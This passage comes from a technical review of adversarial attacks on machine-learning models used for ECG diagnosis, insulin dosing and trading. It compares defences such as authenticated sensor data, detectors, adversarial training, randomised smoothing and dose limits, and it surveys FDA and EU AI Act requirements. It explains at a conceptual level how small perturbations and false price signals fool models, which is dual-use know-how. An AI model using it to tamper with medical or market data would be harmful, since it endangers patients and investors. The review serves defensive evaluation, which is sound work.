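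Timber Hill's system was an extreme case because it responded the same way to trades of any size. Trade size matters more in whole markets. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which doubling a trade increased its lasting effect on the price by only about 7%. A program that learned by trial and error found profitable manipulation there without being told to manipulate or knowing how prices responded. But when prices were very volatile, neither this program nor a conventional statistical method could find the opportunity. The simulation also probably favours the manipulator. The paper cites evidence of a less-than-proportional response only for the immediate effect of individual trades, but the profit in the simulation depends on the lasting effect.

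Other traders' rules can create an opportunity for manipulation even where the market's own response does not. Nicolai and Risteska (2025), in *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints*, show that this can happen when loan terms or volatility targets force investors to trade after a price change. An attacker moves the price, the rule makes others trade in a predictable direction, and the attacker trades against them. They calculate that funds with volatility targets could make manipulation possible even if their total size were well below one day's trading volume. A trading model that reliably sells after a price fall could give an attacker the same opportunity, as could the agents that sold automatically after a 3% loss.

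Competition removes weaknesses, but it can take a while. The experts in the Norwegian case said that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand it and adapt. Yet Timber Hill lost money to the same pattern for four months, despite the exchange's alarms. Few other people traded these shares, so there was little competition to disturb the scheme, which also offered little money.

On balance, the objection is convincing against the idea that an outsider could make large, repeated profits from a tiny false signal in a busy market. It is much weaker where a firm's system responds predictably, trades in a thin market and deals directly with the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker wants to make money, but the Syrian Electronic Army, the group behind the 2013 White House tweet, could wipe billions off the value of shares without placing a trade.

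## Choosing defences and checking that they work

A defence can stop a false signal before it reaches the model, at the model's input, inside the model, or between the model's output and any action. Most research concerns defences inside the model. Defences at the other three points are often cheaper, and they can also stop crude forgeries, whereas training a model against small perturbations will not.

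### Authenticated data and second sources

To authenticate a reading, a sensor calculates a short code from the reading and a secret key, and sends the code with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If someone has changed the reading on the way, the codes don't match. This check detects a shift of 0.01 mV as reliably as a completely false trace. Many glucose monitors don't even encrypt the readings they send over Bluetooth, as Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from the Good Ones*.

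The authentication code has to cover the time or a running count as well as the reading. Otherwise an attacker could resend old readings or change their order undetected, as in the simulated attack that hid dangerous heartbeats without altering any voltages.

Authentication takes little computation, but it is harder to organise, because the companies that make the sensor, the app and the pump have to agree on how to issue and protect the keys. Some older devices also can't accept updates. Authentication can't detect a reading that was already false when the sensor signed it, for example because of electromagnetic interference or because the wearer tampered with the electrodes. A dishonest broker can also sign false prices, unless the exchange has already signed the true ones. Authentication doesn't stop an attacker from distorting the order book with real orders, because those orders are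 authentic.

A second source, such as the extra price feeds that Nehemya and colleagues recommend, can catch some of these cases. With three feeds, a trader could use the middle price, so that one false feed could never push the price outside the range of the two honest ones. Rejecting every mismatch is harder, because the attack that Nehemya and colleagues describe moves prices by only 0.02%. A stock that moves 1% in a typical day moves about 0.02% in ten seconds, so two honest feeds that are ten seconds apart can differ by as much as the attack. A filter tight enough to catch the attack would discard much good data unless the feeds carried precise timestamps. Nehemya and colleagues point out that regulators have more time and could compare many brokers' records after the market behaves strangely.

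The body's response to insulin can also serve as a second source. GlucOS, the insulin system by Venugopalan and colleagues, compares how fast the wearer's glucose falls with how fast it should fall given the insulin delivered. If the gap reaches 30 mg/dL per hour, the system stops giving insulin, and if the gap stays that large for more than two hours, the wearer has to take over. Over 90 days with one user, the gap was at or above the limit 9% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. When the researchers reviewed one week with the user, exercise explained all five episodes that lasted at least half an hour.

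This check is designed to detect changes in the body, and it would probably miss the most dangerous forgery, a reading that is stuck too high. Such a reading makes glucose seem to fall too slowly, but the check only flags glucose that falls faster than expected. Checking in both directions might help, but a snack the patient forgot to record would look much like an attack.

### Filters and detectors

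A filter can remove changes that don't look like a heartbeat, such as rapid jitter. It does little against the smooth attack by Han and colleagues, which averages out the jitter in advance. Jia and Liao used their twelve-lead network to test several defences against this attack.

| Defence | F1 score, no attack | F1 score, smooth attack | Area under the curve, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
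| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

The median filter raised the F1 score by 0.009, far less than the variation between runs. The denoiser made the model easier to fool. Jia and Liao say the denoiser fails because it preserves smooth perturbations, which would explain why it didn't help but not why it did harm.

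A detector is meant to recognise an attack and raise an alarm, rather than clean the signal. Nehemya and colleagues built two for their trading models. The test favoured the detectors, because they were trained on the exact false pattern they would face and the attacker could not adjust it. One detector, which compares each input with the most similar training examples, failed to find the attacks. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both performed worse over the following weeks. The researchers suggest that a detector can recognise a false price movement only if it can predict how the market would normally behave, which the trading model already struggles to do.

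Attacks made up 10% of the data in that test, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. Two-thirds of its alarms are real if one input in ten is an attack, but fewer than one alarm in 50 is real if attacks are one input in a thousand.

Glucose readings are easier to check than prices because the body limits how they can change, but people differ. A detector that has trained on someone whose glucose is often high may accept a false high reading as normal. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore trained detectors only on the patients who were hardest to attack, who also tended to have more normal readings. They first simulated the attack on each of twelve patients and scored the risk at every moment:

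risk = S × (normal forecast − forecast under attack)²

S is a weight for how dangerous the mistake is. It is 64 when the model forecasts high glucose for someone whose glucose is low, and 2 when it forecasts low glucose for someone whose glucose is normal. The researchers chose these weights themselves because they had no access to specialists. Grouping the patients by their risk over time put three in the less vulnerable group.

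Training a nearest-neighbour detector on these three patients instead of all twelve raised its recall, the share of attacks it caught, by 27.5%, but lowered its precision, the share of its alarms that were real, by 5%. For a second detector, which learns a boundary around normal data, the same change raised recall by 16.8% and precision by 7.5%. A third, based on a generative network, caught every attack with either training set, and its precision stayed about the same. Recall means little without precision, because a detector that flags every reading would also catch every attack.

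The result is promising, but it comes from one dataset and one attack. That attack replaces normal readings with high ones, so a detector that treats all high glucose as suspicious would do well. Such a detector could also raise more false alarms for patients whose glucose really is high, the ones who most need insulin. An attacker might also trigger alarms on purpose to make the system discard good readings. Elnawawy and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, which is reasonable if a false alarm leaves a patient without insulin for an hour or two, but not if it does so for a day.

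### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training is the best-tested way to harden a model. Ordinary training looks for weights, θ, that make the loss L small on the original examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each example:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is any perturbation within the budget. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts its weights so that it answers correctly on the altered examples. Many developers also include unaltered examples. A ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation but doesn't slow the finished model.

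In Jia and Liao's tests, adversarial training recovered about two-thirds of the F1 score lost to the attack and barely lowered performance on unaltered recordings. They call this result an "oracle" because they trained the model on the same type of attack they later tested it against.

Wiedeman and Wang tested adversarial training on ensembles, groups of networks that average their answers. It lowered accuracy without an attack much more in one of their two tests than in the other. On single-lead recordings, that accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, to 83.4%. Accuracy under a smooth attack of 0.05 mV rose from 3% to 59%, but at 0.1 mV it was still only 17% after adversarial training. On twelve-lead recordings, accuracy without an attack fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, while accuracy under the weakest smooth attack rose from 29% to 40%.

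Wiedeman and Wang think the networks were too small to learn the more complicated twelve-lead task. But Jia and Liao also used twelve leads and saw no such loss, so the number of leads can't be the whole explanation. The twelve-lead results also probably contain a copying error, because the hardened ensemble has identical scores under smooth and ordinary attacks at all four budgets.

For a trading model, even a modest loss of accuracy from a defence can cost more than the attack. Nehemya and colleagues retrained their model on data in which 40% of the examples had been attacked. The attacker then got a predicted rise for around 70% of inputs, down from over 90%. Without an attack, the share would be about 50%, so the defence removed roughly half of the effect. But directional accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, which roughly halved the model's advantage over a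 coin toss. The firm would lose the profit from that accuracy every day, whether or not anyone attacked it.

Nehemya and colleagues conclude that making models more robust is unsuitable for trading. This conclusion is too broad, because it is based on one way of retraining against one fixed pattern. However, a real attacker could compute a new pattern for the retrained model, which would make the defence look worse.

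### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no small change will alter the answer. The software makes many copies of a trace, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small perturbation makes little difference to this vote because the noise is larger than the perturbation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for any perturbation shorter than

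R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The noise has standard deviation σ, and p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer. p must be more than half. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% gives 2.33.

R is an overall (Euclidean) length, which makes the guarantee weak for long signals. Suppose the noise is 0.1 mV and 99% of the copies agree, so R is 0.233 mV. In a 10-second trace with 3,000 samples, a perturbation that moves every sample by ε has a length of √3,000 × ε, or about 55ε. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to about 0.004 mV per sample, less than half the 0.01 mV budget of the original smooth attack. Covering that budget would take noise of about 0.24 mV, which could hide the P wave. For a 30-second trace, the guaranteed change per sample is even smaller.

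The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a wrong diagnosis can be just as stable as a right one. Estimating p reliably requires running the model hundreds or thousands of times per trace. That may be acceptable for a stored recording, but it is slow for a bedside monitor and far too slow for fast trading.

Jia and Liao designed CPR, published in December 2025, to avoid this delay by processing each trace only once. CPR produces two internal descriptions of each trace, one of the heartbeats (the P wave, QRS complex and T wave) and one of everything else. It is trained to keep the heartbeat description the same when the background changes or when a one-step attack alters the trace, so it is partly a form of adversarial training.

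CPR and randomised smoothing had the same F1 score, 0.632, under the smooth attack, but a score against one type of attack doesn't support the paper's claim that CPR matches smoothing's certified robustness. Smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a given size, and CPR doesn't. The proof in the appendix covers only a simplified, linear version of CPR and only changes outside the heartbeats, so an attacker could still change the heartbeats themselves. Like CPR, adversarial training needs only one pass per trace, and it scored higher. CPR might still take less computation to train or protect better against unfamiliar attacks, but the paper doesn't test this.

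### Limiting how fast the output can change

A developer can also build a model so that a small change to its input can't cause a large change in its output. Mathematically, the model has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, used units that calculate

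output = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ are learned weights and b is a learned constant. If no input moves by more than 0.01, no output can either, so K is 1. Stacking several layers of these units keeps K at 1. If one diagnosis leads the others by more than 0.02, an input change of 0.01 can't overturn it.

But Chen and colleagues used these units only in the last part of their network. Ordinary layers process the ECG first, and nothing limits how much a small change can grow there, so the network as a whole has no guarantee. The researchers also relied on adversarial training.

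They tested it on single heartbeats from a version of MIT-BIH, a standard collection, in which each beat's height runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 92.4% without an attack and 85.3% at a budget of 0.1, the one used in training. It fell to 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3. The paper's headline score is 91.03%, which it defines as accuracy without an attack multiplied by average accuracy across the budgets. That score can't be right, because if attacks only lower accuracy, neither number can be above 92.4% and their product can't be above about 85%. Applying the definition to the published accuracies gives roughly 61%.

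### Networks that fail differently

An ensemble offers little protection if one perturbation can fool all its members. Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways to make the members differ. The first penalises a network during training if another network's internal features can predict its own. The second gives each network a different set of frequencies from the ECG. The penalty added about ten minutes to each network's six hours of training, and splitting the frequencies added no noticeable time.

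The networks' disagreement can then show when a doctor should look at the trace:

uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is zero when a prediction gives one diagnosis a probability of 100% and one bit when it is split evenly between two. If one network gives 100% to a normal rhythm and another gives 100% to atrial fibrillation, their average is an even split and the uncertainty is one bit. If both networks give each diagnosis 50%, the uncertainty is zero because their predictions match, even though the trace is ambiguous to both. The uncertainty is also zero if an attack makes both networks give 100% to the same wrong diagnosis.

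On twelve-lead recordings, the varied ensemble, which combined the two methods, was 80.3% accurate without an attack, the same as an ordinary ensemble. Under strong attacks, with a budget of 0.15, both ensembles got every trace wrong. But the varied ensemble marked 76% of its errors under the smooth attack as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Its flags were less reliable on unattacked recordings, where it was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary ensemble.

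These attacks were designed to make the ensemble wrong, but not to make its members agree. An attacker who knows that doubtful traces go to a doctor would try to do both, so the 76% is probably optimistic.

### Limits on what the model can do

A limit on the final action works even if every earlier defence fails. The insulin-dosing system GlucOS pairs a learned model, which predicts meals and gives insulin early, with a simple formula that responds only to current glucose and earlier doses. Venugopalan and colleagues reasoned that any two correct methods should give about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because both have to cover the same food. GlucOS therefore adds up the difference between the two methods' doses over the past three hours. The learned model's total may exceed the formula's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without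 eating. If it exceeds that limit, the system reduces the model's doses.

Suppose someone needs one unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. A malicious model could give three unneeded units, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL if nothing counteracted them. But the liver keeps releasing glucose, which uses up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The limit makes an overdose much less dangerous, but it doesn't rule out low glucose.

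The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, using a model that gave ten times the correct dose. The table shows the percentage of time that the patients' blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Diabetes guidelines recommend at least 70% of the time.

| Model controlling the pump | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct learned model | 88.4% | 86.8% |
| Model giving ten times the dose | 0% | 78.2% |

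Without the limit, the simulated patients under attack had constantly low glucose, which would have killed real people. With the limit, they met the guideline on average. The paper doesn't report how much of the other 22% of the time their glucose was low, which matters more than the total because low glucose is the main danger of an overdose. A tenfold overdose is a crude attack, and an attacker who knew the limit could stay just below it.

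The limit reduces performance only slightly when the learned model works properly. The simple formula alone kept patients in range 82.5% of the time, so the limited model preserved most of the benefit of learning. Adolescents were the exception and benefited little, with 82.4% of time in range for the limited model and 82.0% for the simple formula. One person has used the full system in daily life. During a week with the learned model, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never low, and the simple formula's doses replaced the model's doses 27% of the time. This suggests the limit is practical, but one careful user's week can't show that it is safe.

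GlucOS also checks each message to the pump against the dose the system ordered, because the software that controls the pump could be faulty or malicious. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the researchers altered this software to add, drop and change commands, and GlucOS caught every change.

Neither limit helps against a forged glucose reading, and Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor has not been tampered with. The simple formula uses the same sensor as the learned model, so if an attacker changes a reading from 110 to 190, both recommend more insulin and the limit rises too. A fixed maximum dose per hour would still apply, but it has to be high enough to cover a large meal.

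The wearer is the last defence. GlucOS fits a line to the past 20 minutes of readings and sends an alert if the line reaches low glucose within 15 minutes. Six students with diabetes used these alerts for two months, and the share of time they spent with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no comparison group, and nobody attacked the students' sensors. Falsely high readings would prevent these alerts too, so the wearer also needs a finger-prick meter.

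A trading firm can similarly cap its positions, order sizes and losses in software that the model can't change. These caps work whatever caused the bad forecast, but they also block some good trades. How the software responds to a loss also matters. In the simulated crashes described earlier, automatic selling after a loss made the fall much worse, while stopping new trades did not.

### Attack the defended model

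Many defences look good only because they were tested with an attack made for a different model. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on the single-lead recordings from the 2017 competition. They first made smooth perturbations for an undefended network and tried them on the defended ones, then made new perturbations for each defended network.

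| Defence | Accuracy, attack made for the undefended network | Accuracy, attack made for the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large gradients during training, seems to solve most of the problem in the first test but has no effect in the second. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also loses most of its benefit in the second test. Adversarial training remains effective, and combining it with distillation adds about two points but requires training two networks.

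Shao and colleagues copied the rarer recordings to balance the data before they split it into training and test sets. Copies of the same recording therefore probably appear in both sets, which would make all the accuracies too high. The comparison between the columns should be more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

They also tried a black-box method called a boundary attack, but only with perturbations made for undefended networks. Every defence scored between 88% and 91%, which shows only that the perturbations transferred badly. A boundary attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, so it nearly always succeeds against the model it targets. It would be more useful to report how large a change the attack needed to fool each defended network.

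### Look for hidden weaknesses

Gradient masking can make a vulnerable model look robust to gradient attacks. Suppose a model rounds every voltage to the nearest 0.1 mV. Moving a sample from 0.141 to 0.142 mV then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient attacks have no direction to follow. But moving it from 0.149 to 0.151 mV changes the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2 mV. An attacker can still find the weakness by trying different inputs or by using a substitute model without the rounding.

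This probably happened with the recurrent network in Goldblum and colleagues' order-book experiment. The network held up better than the perceptron against gradient attacks but did worst against orders prepared on other models. The change in ranking is a strong warning sign, although the two tests measure success differently.

Some papers present gradient masking as a strength. Shao and colleagues describe an ECG network with no usable gradients as immune to traditional white-box attacks, but they also report that a black-box attack could fool it.

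Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- An attack that only queries the model, or transfers from another model, beats one with full knowledge.
- Accuracy stays well above zero when the attacker can change the signal without limit.
- Accuracy rises under attack.

The network by Chen and colleagues shows some of these signs on twelve-lead recordings. Its accuracy was 84.9% without an attack and 86.7% under a one-step attack, but the difference is only eight recordings out of 450 and could be chance. A more serious sign is the gap between two gradient attacks with the same budget of 0.01. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps left accuracy unchanged at 84.9%, while an attack that carries momentum from one step to the next cut it to 61.3%. The network's worst-case accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 61.3%.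 Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can effectively withstand various attacks.

A tester should run several kinds of attack, including one that doesn't use gradients, and report the worst result at each budget. It is even better to count a recording as safe only if every attack fails on it, because different attacks may fool the model on different patients.

### Compare the gain with the cost

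Adversarial training made Wiedeman and Wang's twelve-lead ensemble 22 points less accurate on normal recordings and 11 points more accurate under the weakest smooth attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the hardened ensemble is better only if more than about two-thirds of recordings are under attack. No hospital faces a rate anywhere near that. On single-lead recordings with an attack of 0.05 mV, the hardened ensemble is better if more than about one recording in 120 is under attack. That is still a high rate, but a clinic that alters its own recordings for profit could reach it. Both thresholds would be lower if a missed attack did far more harm than an ordinary error.

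The largest change allowed in a robustness test should match the largest change that the other defences let through. If a simple check rejects changes above 0.1 before they reach the heartbeat network by Chen and colleagues, the network's poor accuracy at 0.3 matters much less.

A buyer should also ask what a developer means by "robust". *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used adversarial training to help a model learn from fewer recordings of children's hearts. With a tenth of the data, the model's area under the curve was within 0.03 of its score with the full set. That would be valuable for a small hospital, but the researchers did not test the trained model under attack.

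## What medical device regulators ask for

Neither the US nor the EU sets a figure for how much deliberate tampering a medical model must withstand. US law requires makers of connected devices to manage security risks, but the Food and Drug Administration's advice on adversarial inputs is still a draft. An EU law covers adversarial inputs, but its requirements won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

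### The US law on connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under its February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA considers a device able to connect if it has a Bluetooth link or a USB port, even if the maker never meant it to go online.

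The maker of a cyber device has to provide:

- a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities once the device is on sale
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure, including regular patches and faster ones for critical flaws
- a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

These duties have applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. They apply to devices the FDA authorised earlier only if the maker changes the device in a way that requires a new submission. Makers must also follow the FDA's quality-management rules and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

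Section 524B doesn't mention machine learning, and it isn't clear whether a model's sensitivity to small perturbations counts as a vulnerability. The law requires regular patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities". If a researcher publishes a perturbation that fools a company's ECG classifier, the company could argue that the risk is acceptable because an attacker would struggle to reach the signal.

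### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's February guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can meet the law in another way. The revision also changed little of substance. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that it mainly aligns the text with new quality rules and mandates no specific technical measures.

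A device maker can't easily ignore the guidance, because the FDA can refuse a device whose security it finds inadequate. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker couldn't supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the older product it was compared with, which would block the usual route to market.

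Several of the FDA's recommendations for devices in general would also help against attacks on signals. The FDA advises makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. That covers attacks that alter a heart trace and those that delay or reorder heartbeats without changing any voltages. The FDA also recommends that devices check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, especially on the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. It warns against relying on the simple error-detecting codes that many devices use to catch transmission faults. Those codes involve no secret, so an attacker who changes a reading can calculate a matching code.

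The FDA also tells makers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents, because deliberate attacks don't follow historical rates. Makers should assess the danger to patients separately. A maker therefore can't leave adversarial perturbations out of its security assessment just because nobody has recorded a patient harmed by one.

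### The draft on AI

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists seven risks that an attacker could create or exploit: data poisoning, model theft or inversion (working out details of a model or its data), model evasion (the FDA's term for an evasion attack), data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. The entry on performance drift is also relevant to patient monitoring because it includes an attacker who shifts the input slightly over time.

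The FDA suggests defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that the input follows expected patterns. It also asks makers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy from adversarial training. This is sensible, since one twelve-lead ECG ensemble lost 22 percentage points. Input checks can catch crude forgeries, but a smooth perturbation of 0.01 mV would probably pass them.

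The draft's minimum tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, are a poor match for this threat. In fuzz testing, a tester feeds the software malformed data, such as a file with missing samples or impossible voltages, and looks for crashes and other faults. An adversarial ECG is a valid file, and random changes are very unlikely to match the specific change that fools the model. In penetration testing, a specialist tries to break into the system, and might stop after proving that an outsider can alter a trace, without checking how large an alteration the model can tolerate. A maker could therefore complete both tests without running a gradient attack.

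Reviewers can still ask for more, because the draft also asks makers to explain why their tests suit their model's risks. In Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers who advise device companies report a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security since the draft came out. Some of these questions were about products whose only connection was a single USB port.

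The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft, which it put on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Like the draft, the final version will be a set of recommendations.

Makers can also use a 2025 report called CR515 from AAMI, a US association that writes medical device standards. According to Hogan Lovells, it describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including adversarial evasion, tampering with a model's output and compromised components from other suppliers. It supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for managing security risks, with advice on machine learning. The FDA has formally recognised CR515, so makers can cite it in a submission, but they don't have to use it.

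### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Unlike the FDA's advice, this will be a legal duty, but "where appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement and Article 15 sets no test or threshold.

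An ECG classifier would normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an amending law that postpones the duties for high-risk systems, partly to allow time for technical standards. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

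The same law narrows the term "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically be high-risk if its failure poses no danger. A feature that tidies a bedside monitor's display might benefit, but one that decides when to sound the alarm should not.

The Act's effect on medical devices could still change. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that the EU can now switch off duties in the Act that duplicate a product's own safety rules. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through the medical device rules. Those rules already require protection against unauthorised access, but they don't mention adversarial inputs.

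In 2021, the UK, US and Canadian device regulators jointly published ten short principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for robust cybersecurity but contain no advice on adversarial inputs.

### What the maker of an ECG classifier would file

Suppose a company wants to sell a pocket ECG recorder in the US. The recorder sends 30-second traces by Bluetooth to a phone app, which forwards them to the company's server. There, a neural network labels each trace, and a doctor reviews any labeled atrial fibrillation. The server also accepts traces from another company's monitor. The recorder's maker would probably use the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices reach the market this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

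| Part of the file | Contents for this product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could alter a trace at the electrodes, recorder, phone, server or outside monitor | Recommended |
| System diagrams | All connections, how updates arrive, and how one attack could harm many patients | Recommended |
| Security tests | Malformed files, attempted break-ins, and proof that each control works | Recommended |
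| Attacks on the model | Error rates under deliberate changes of stated sizes | No specific test recommended |
| Vulnerability plan | How the company will find, fix and disclose flaws after launch | Required by section 524B |
| Software list | Every component, including open-source ones | Required by section 524B |
| Performance monitoring plan | How the company will notice that the classifier has become less accurate | Usually optional for a 510(k) |

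The threat model should connect each threat to a control and a test. For example, an attacker might hide atrial fibrillation by altering an ECG trace on its way from the phone to the server. The control is an authentication code that the recorder adds to every trace, and the test is to alter a trace and confirm that the server rejects it.

An authentication code doesn't protect the signal at every point. The recorder will authenticate a signal that someone has already disturbed at the electrodes, and the other company's monitor may not be able to add a code at all. The company most needs to know how the model responds to traces altered at these two points. The diagram showing how an attack could harm many patients should include the server, because an intruder there could add one universal perturbation to every trace.

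The company then has to decide how many patients to test. If an attack fails on all of 59 randomly chosen patients with atrial fibrillation, the company can be 95% confident that the attack would work on fewer than 5% of such patients (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need 299 patients and no successful attacks. Either result applies only to the attack the company tried, at the size it chose.

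The vulnerability plan in the table would deal with problems such as a newly discovered flaw in the Bluetooth software, while the performance plan covers accuracy. For the performance plan, the FDA suggests that makers watch for changes in patients, in how common a disease is and in the input data, including missing values and duplicate records. An adversarial trace has no missing values or duplicate records, so checking for these wouldn't reveal it, and the company would have to look for its effects.

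Suppose the server receives 2,000 traces a week, each from a different patient, and normally labels 9% of them as atrial fibrillation. That is 180 a week, with a standard deviation of about 13. An attack that hid half of the cases would reduce the count to 90, which the company should notice at once. But nobody would notice an attack that hid the condition in one patient, because the weekly count normally varies by much more than one.

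The company can also use the same count to detect fraud if it keeps a separate count for each clinic. A clinic that sends 50 traces a week would normally have about 45 positive results in ten weeks, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If the clinic altered traces to double that number, the count would be seven standard deviations above normal. The company would need to compare the count with the clinic's own earlier results, since a specialist heart clinic might have a high rate without any fraud.

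### Budget, attack and pass mark

Regulators let the manufacturer choose the perturbation budget, and that choice can determine whether a model looks robust. Wiedeman and Wang's single-lead ensemble, hardened with adversarial training, looks fairly robust at 0.05 mV but almost useless at 0.1 mV, so a company could give a misleading picture by reporting only the 0.05 mV result.

The type of attack matters as much, since some of the defences that Shao and colleagues tested lost most or all of their benefit against attacks designed to defeat them. The draft doesn't specify which type of attack a maker should use.

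There is also no pass mark for attack tests. For clinical studies, the FDA recommends that makers set clinically justified success criteria before they start. It could easily ask for the same in attack tests, so that a company couldn't choose its attack budget after seeing the results. The draft doesn't include attack results in the information it recommends for a device's public summary, so a hospital may have to ask the maker for them.

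A company might also retrain its model after launch. The FDA's February guidance recommends a shorter set of security documents for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. This makes sense for ordinary software, but retraining a neural network can change which perturbations fool it and how large they have to be. A company could replace a model hardened against attacks with a more vulnerable one and still classify the change as unlikely to affect cybersecurity.

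The required software list may have a similar gap when a company builds its classifier on a public foundation model. The law requires the list to cover software components, and it isn't clear that a file of downloaded model weights counts as one. Listing the weights anyway would help hospitals see which of their products share a weakness.

### Are general security rules enough?

There is a good case for relying on general rules. Authentication stops an attacker from altering a trace in transit by any amount, whereas even the best adversarial training only helps against small changes. Setting a fixed limit, in millivolts, on the changes a model must withstand would also encourage companies to train for the official test, and the limit could soon be out of date. General rules let reviewers ask more of an insulin pump than of a simple thermometer. The Congressional Research Service reports that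 some stakeholders consider the FDA's existing powers adequate, while others want new ones, especially for monitoring AI devices after launch. That debate is about AI devices in general, not adversarial attacks.

Elnawawy and colleagues found that the makers of authorised AI devices rarely considered, in their public filings, the risk of attacks through other companies' equipment. But the FDA had authorised all of those devices by late 2022, before section 524B took effect, so the survey can't show whether the law has led manufacturers to consider this risk more often.

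The FDA's current guidance asks makers to include other devices, phones and hospital networks in their analysis, and to consider adding their own protection on top of Bluetooth's. But a maker often can't fix the problems it finds. The company in the example can't update another firm's heart monitor or make it authenticate its traces, though it can refuse the connection, run its own checks on the traces, or warn the user. A hospital might be able to respond to a warning by isolating the monitor on its network, but a patient at home probably can't.

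General security rules also give less protection against people who are allowed to handle the signal, such as the hospital staff whom Ono and colleagues consider the most likely attackers. Money is the best-documented motive for an attack, but fraud may be partly outside the FDA's remit. The agency reviews whether a device is safe and effective, and the law does not count software for a health care facility's administrative support as a device. A model that an insurer uses only to approve claims is therefore probably not a device.

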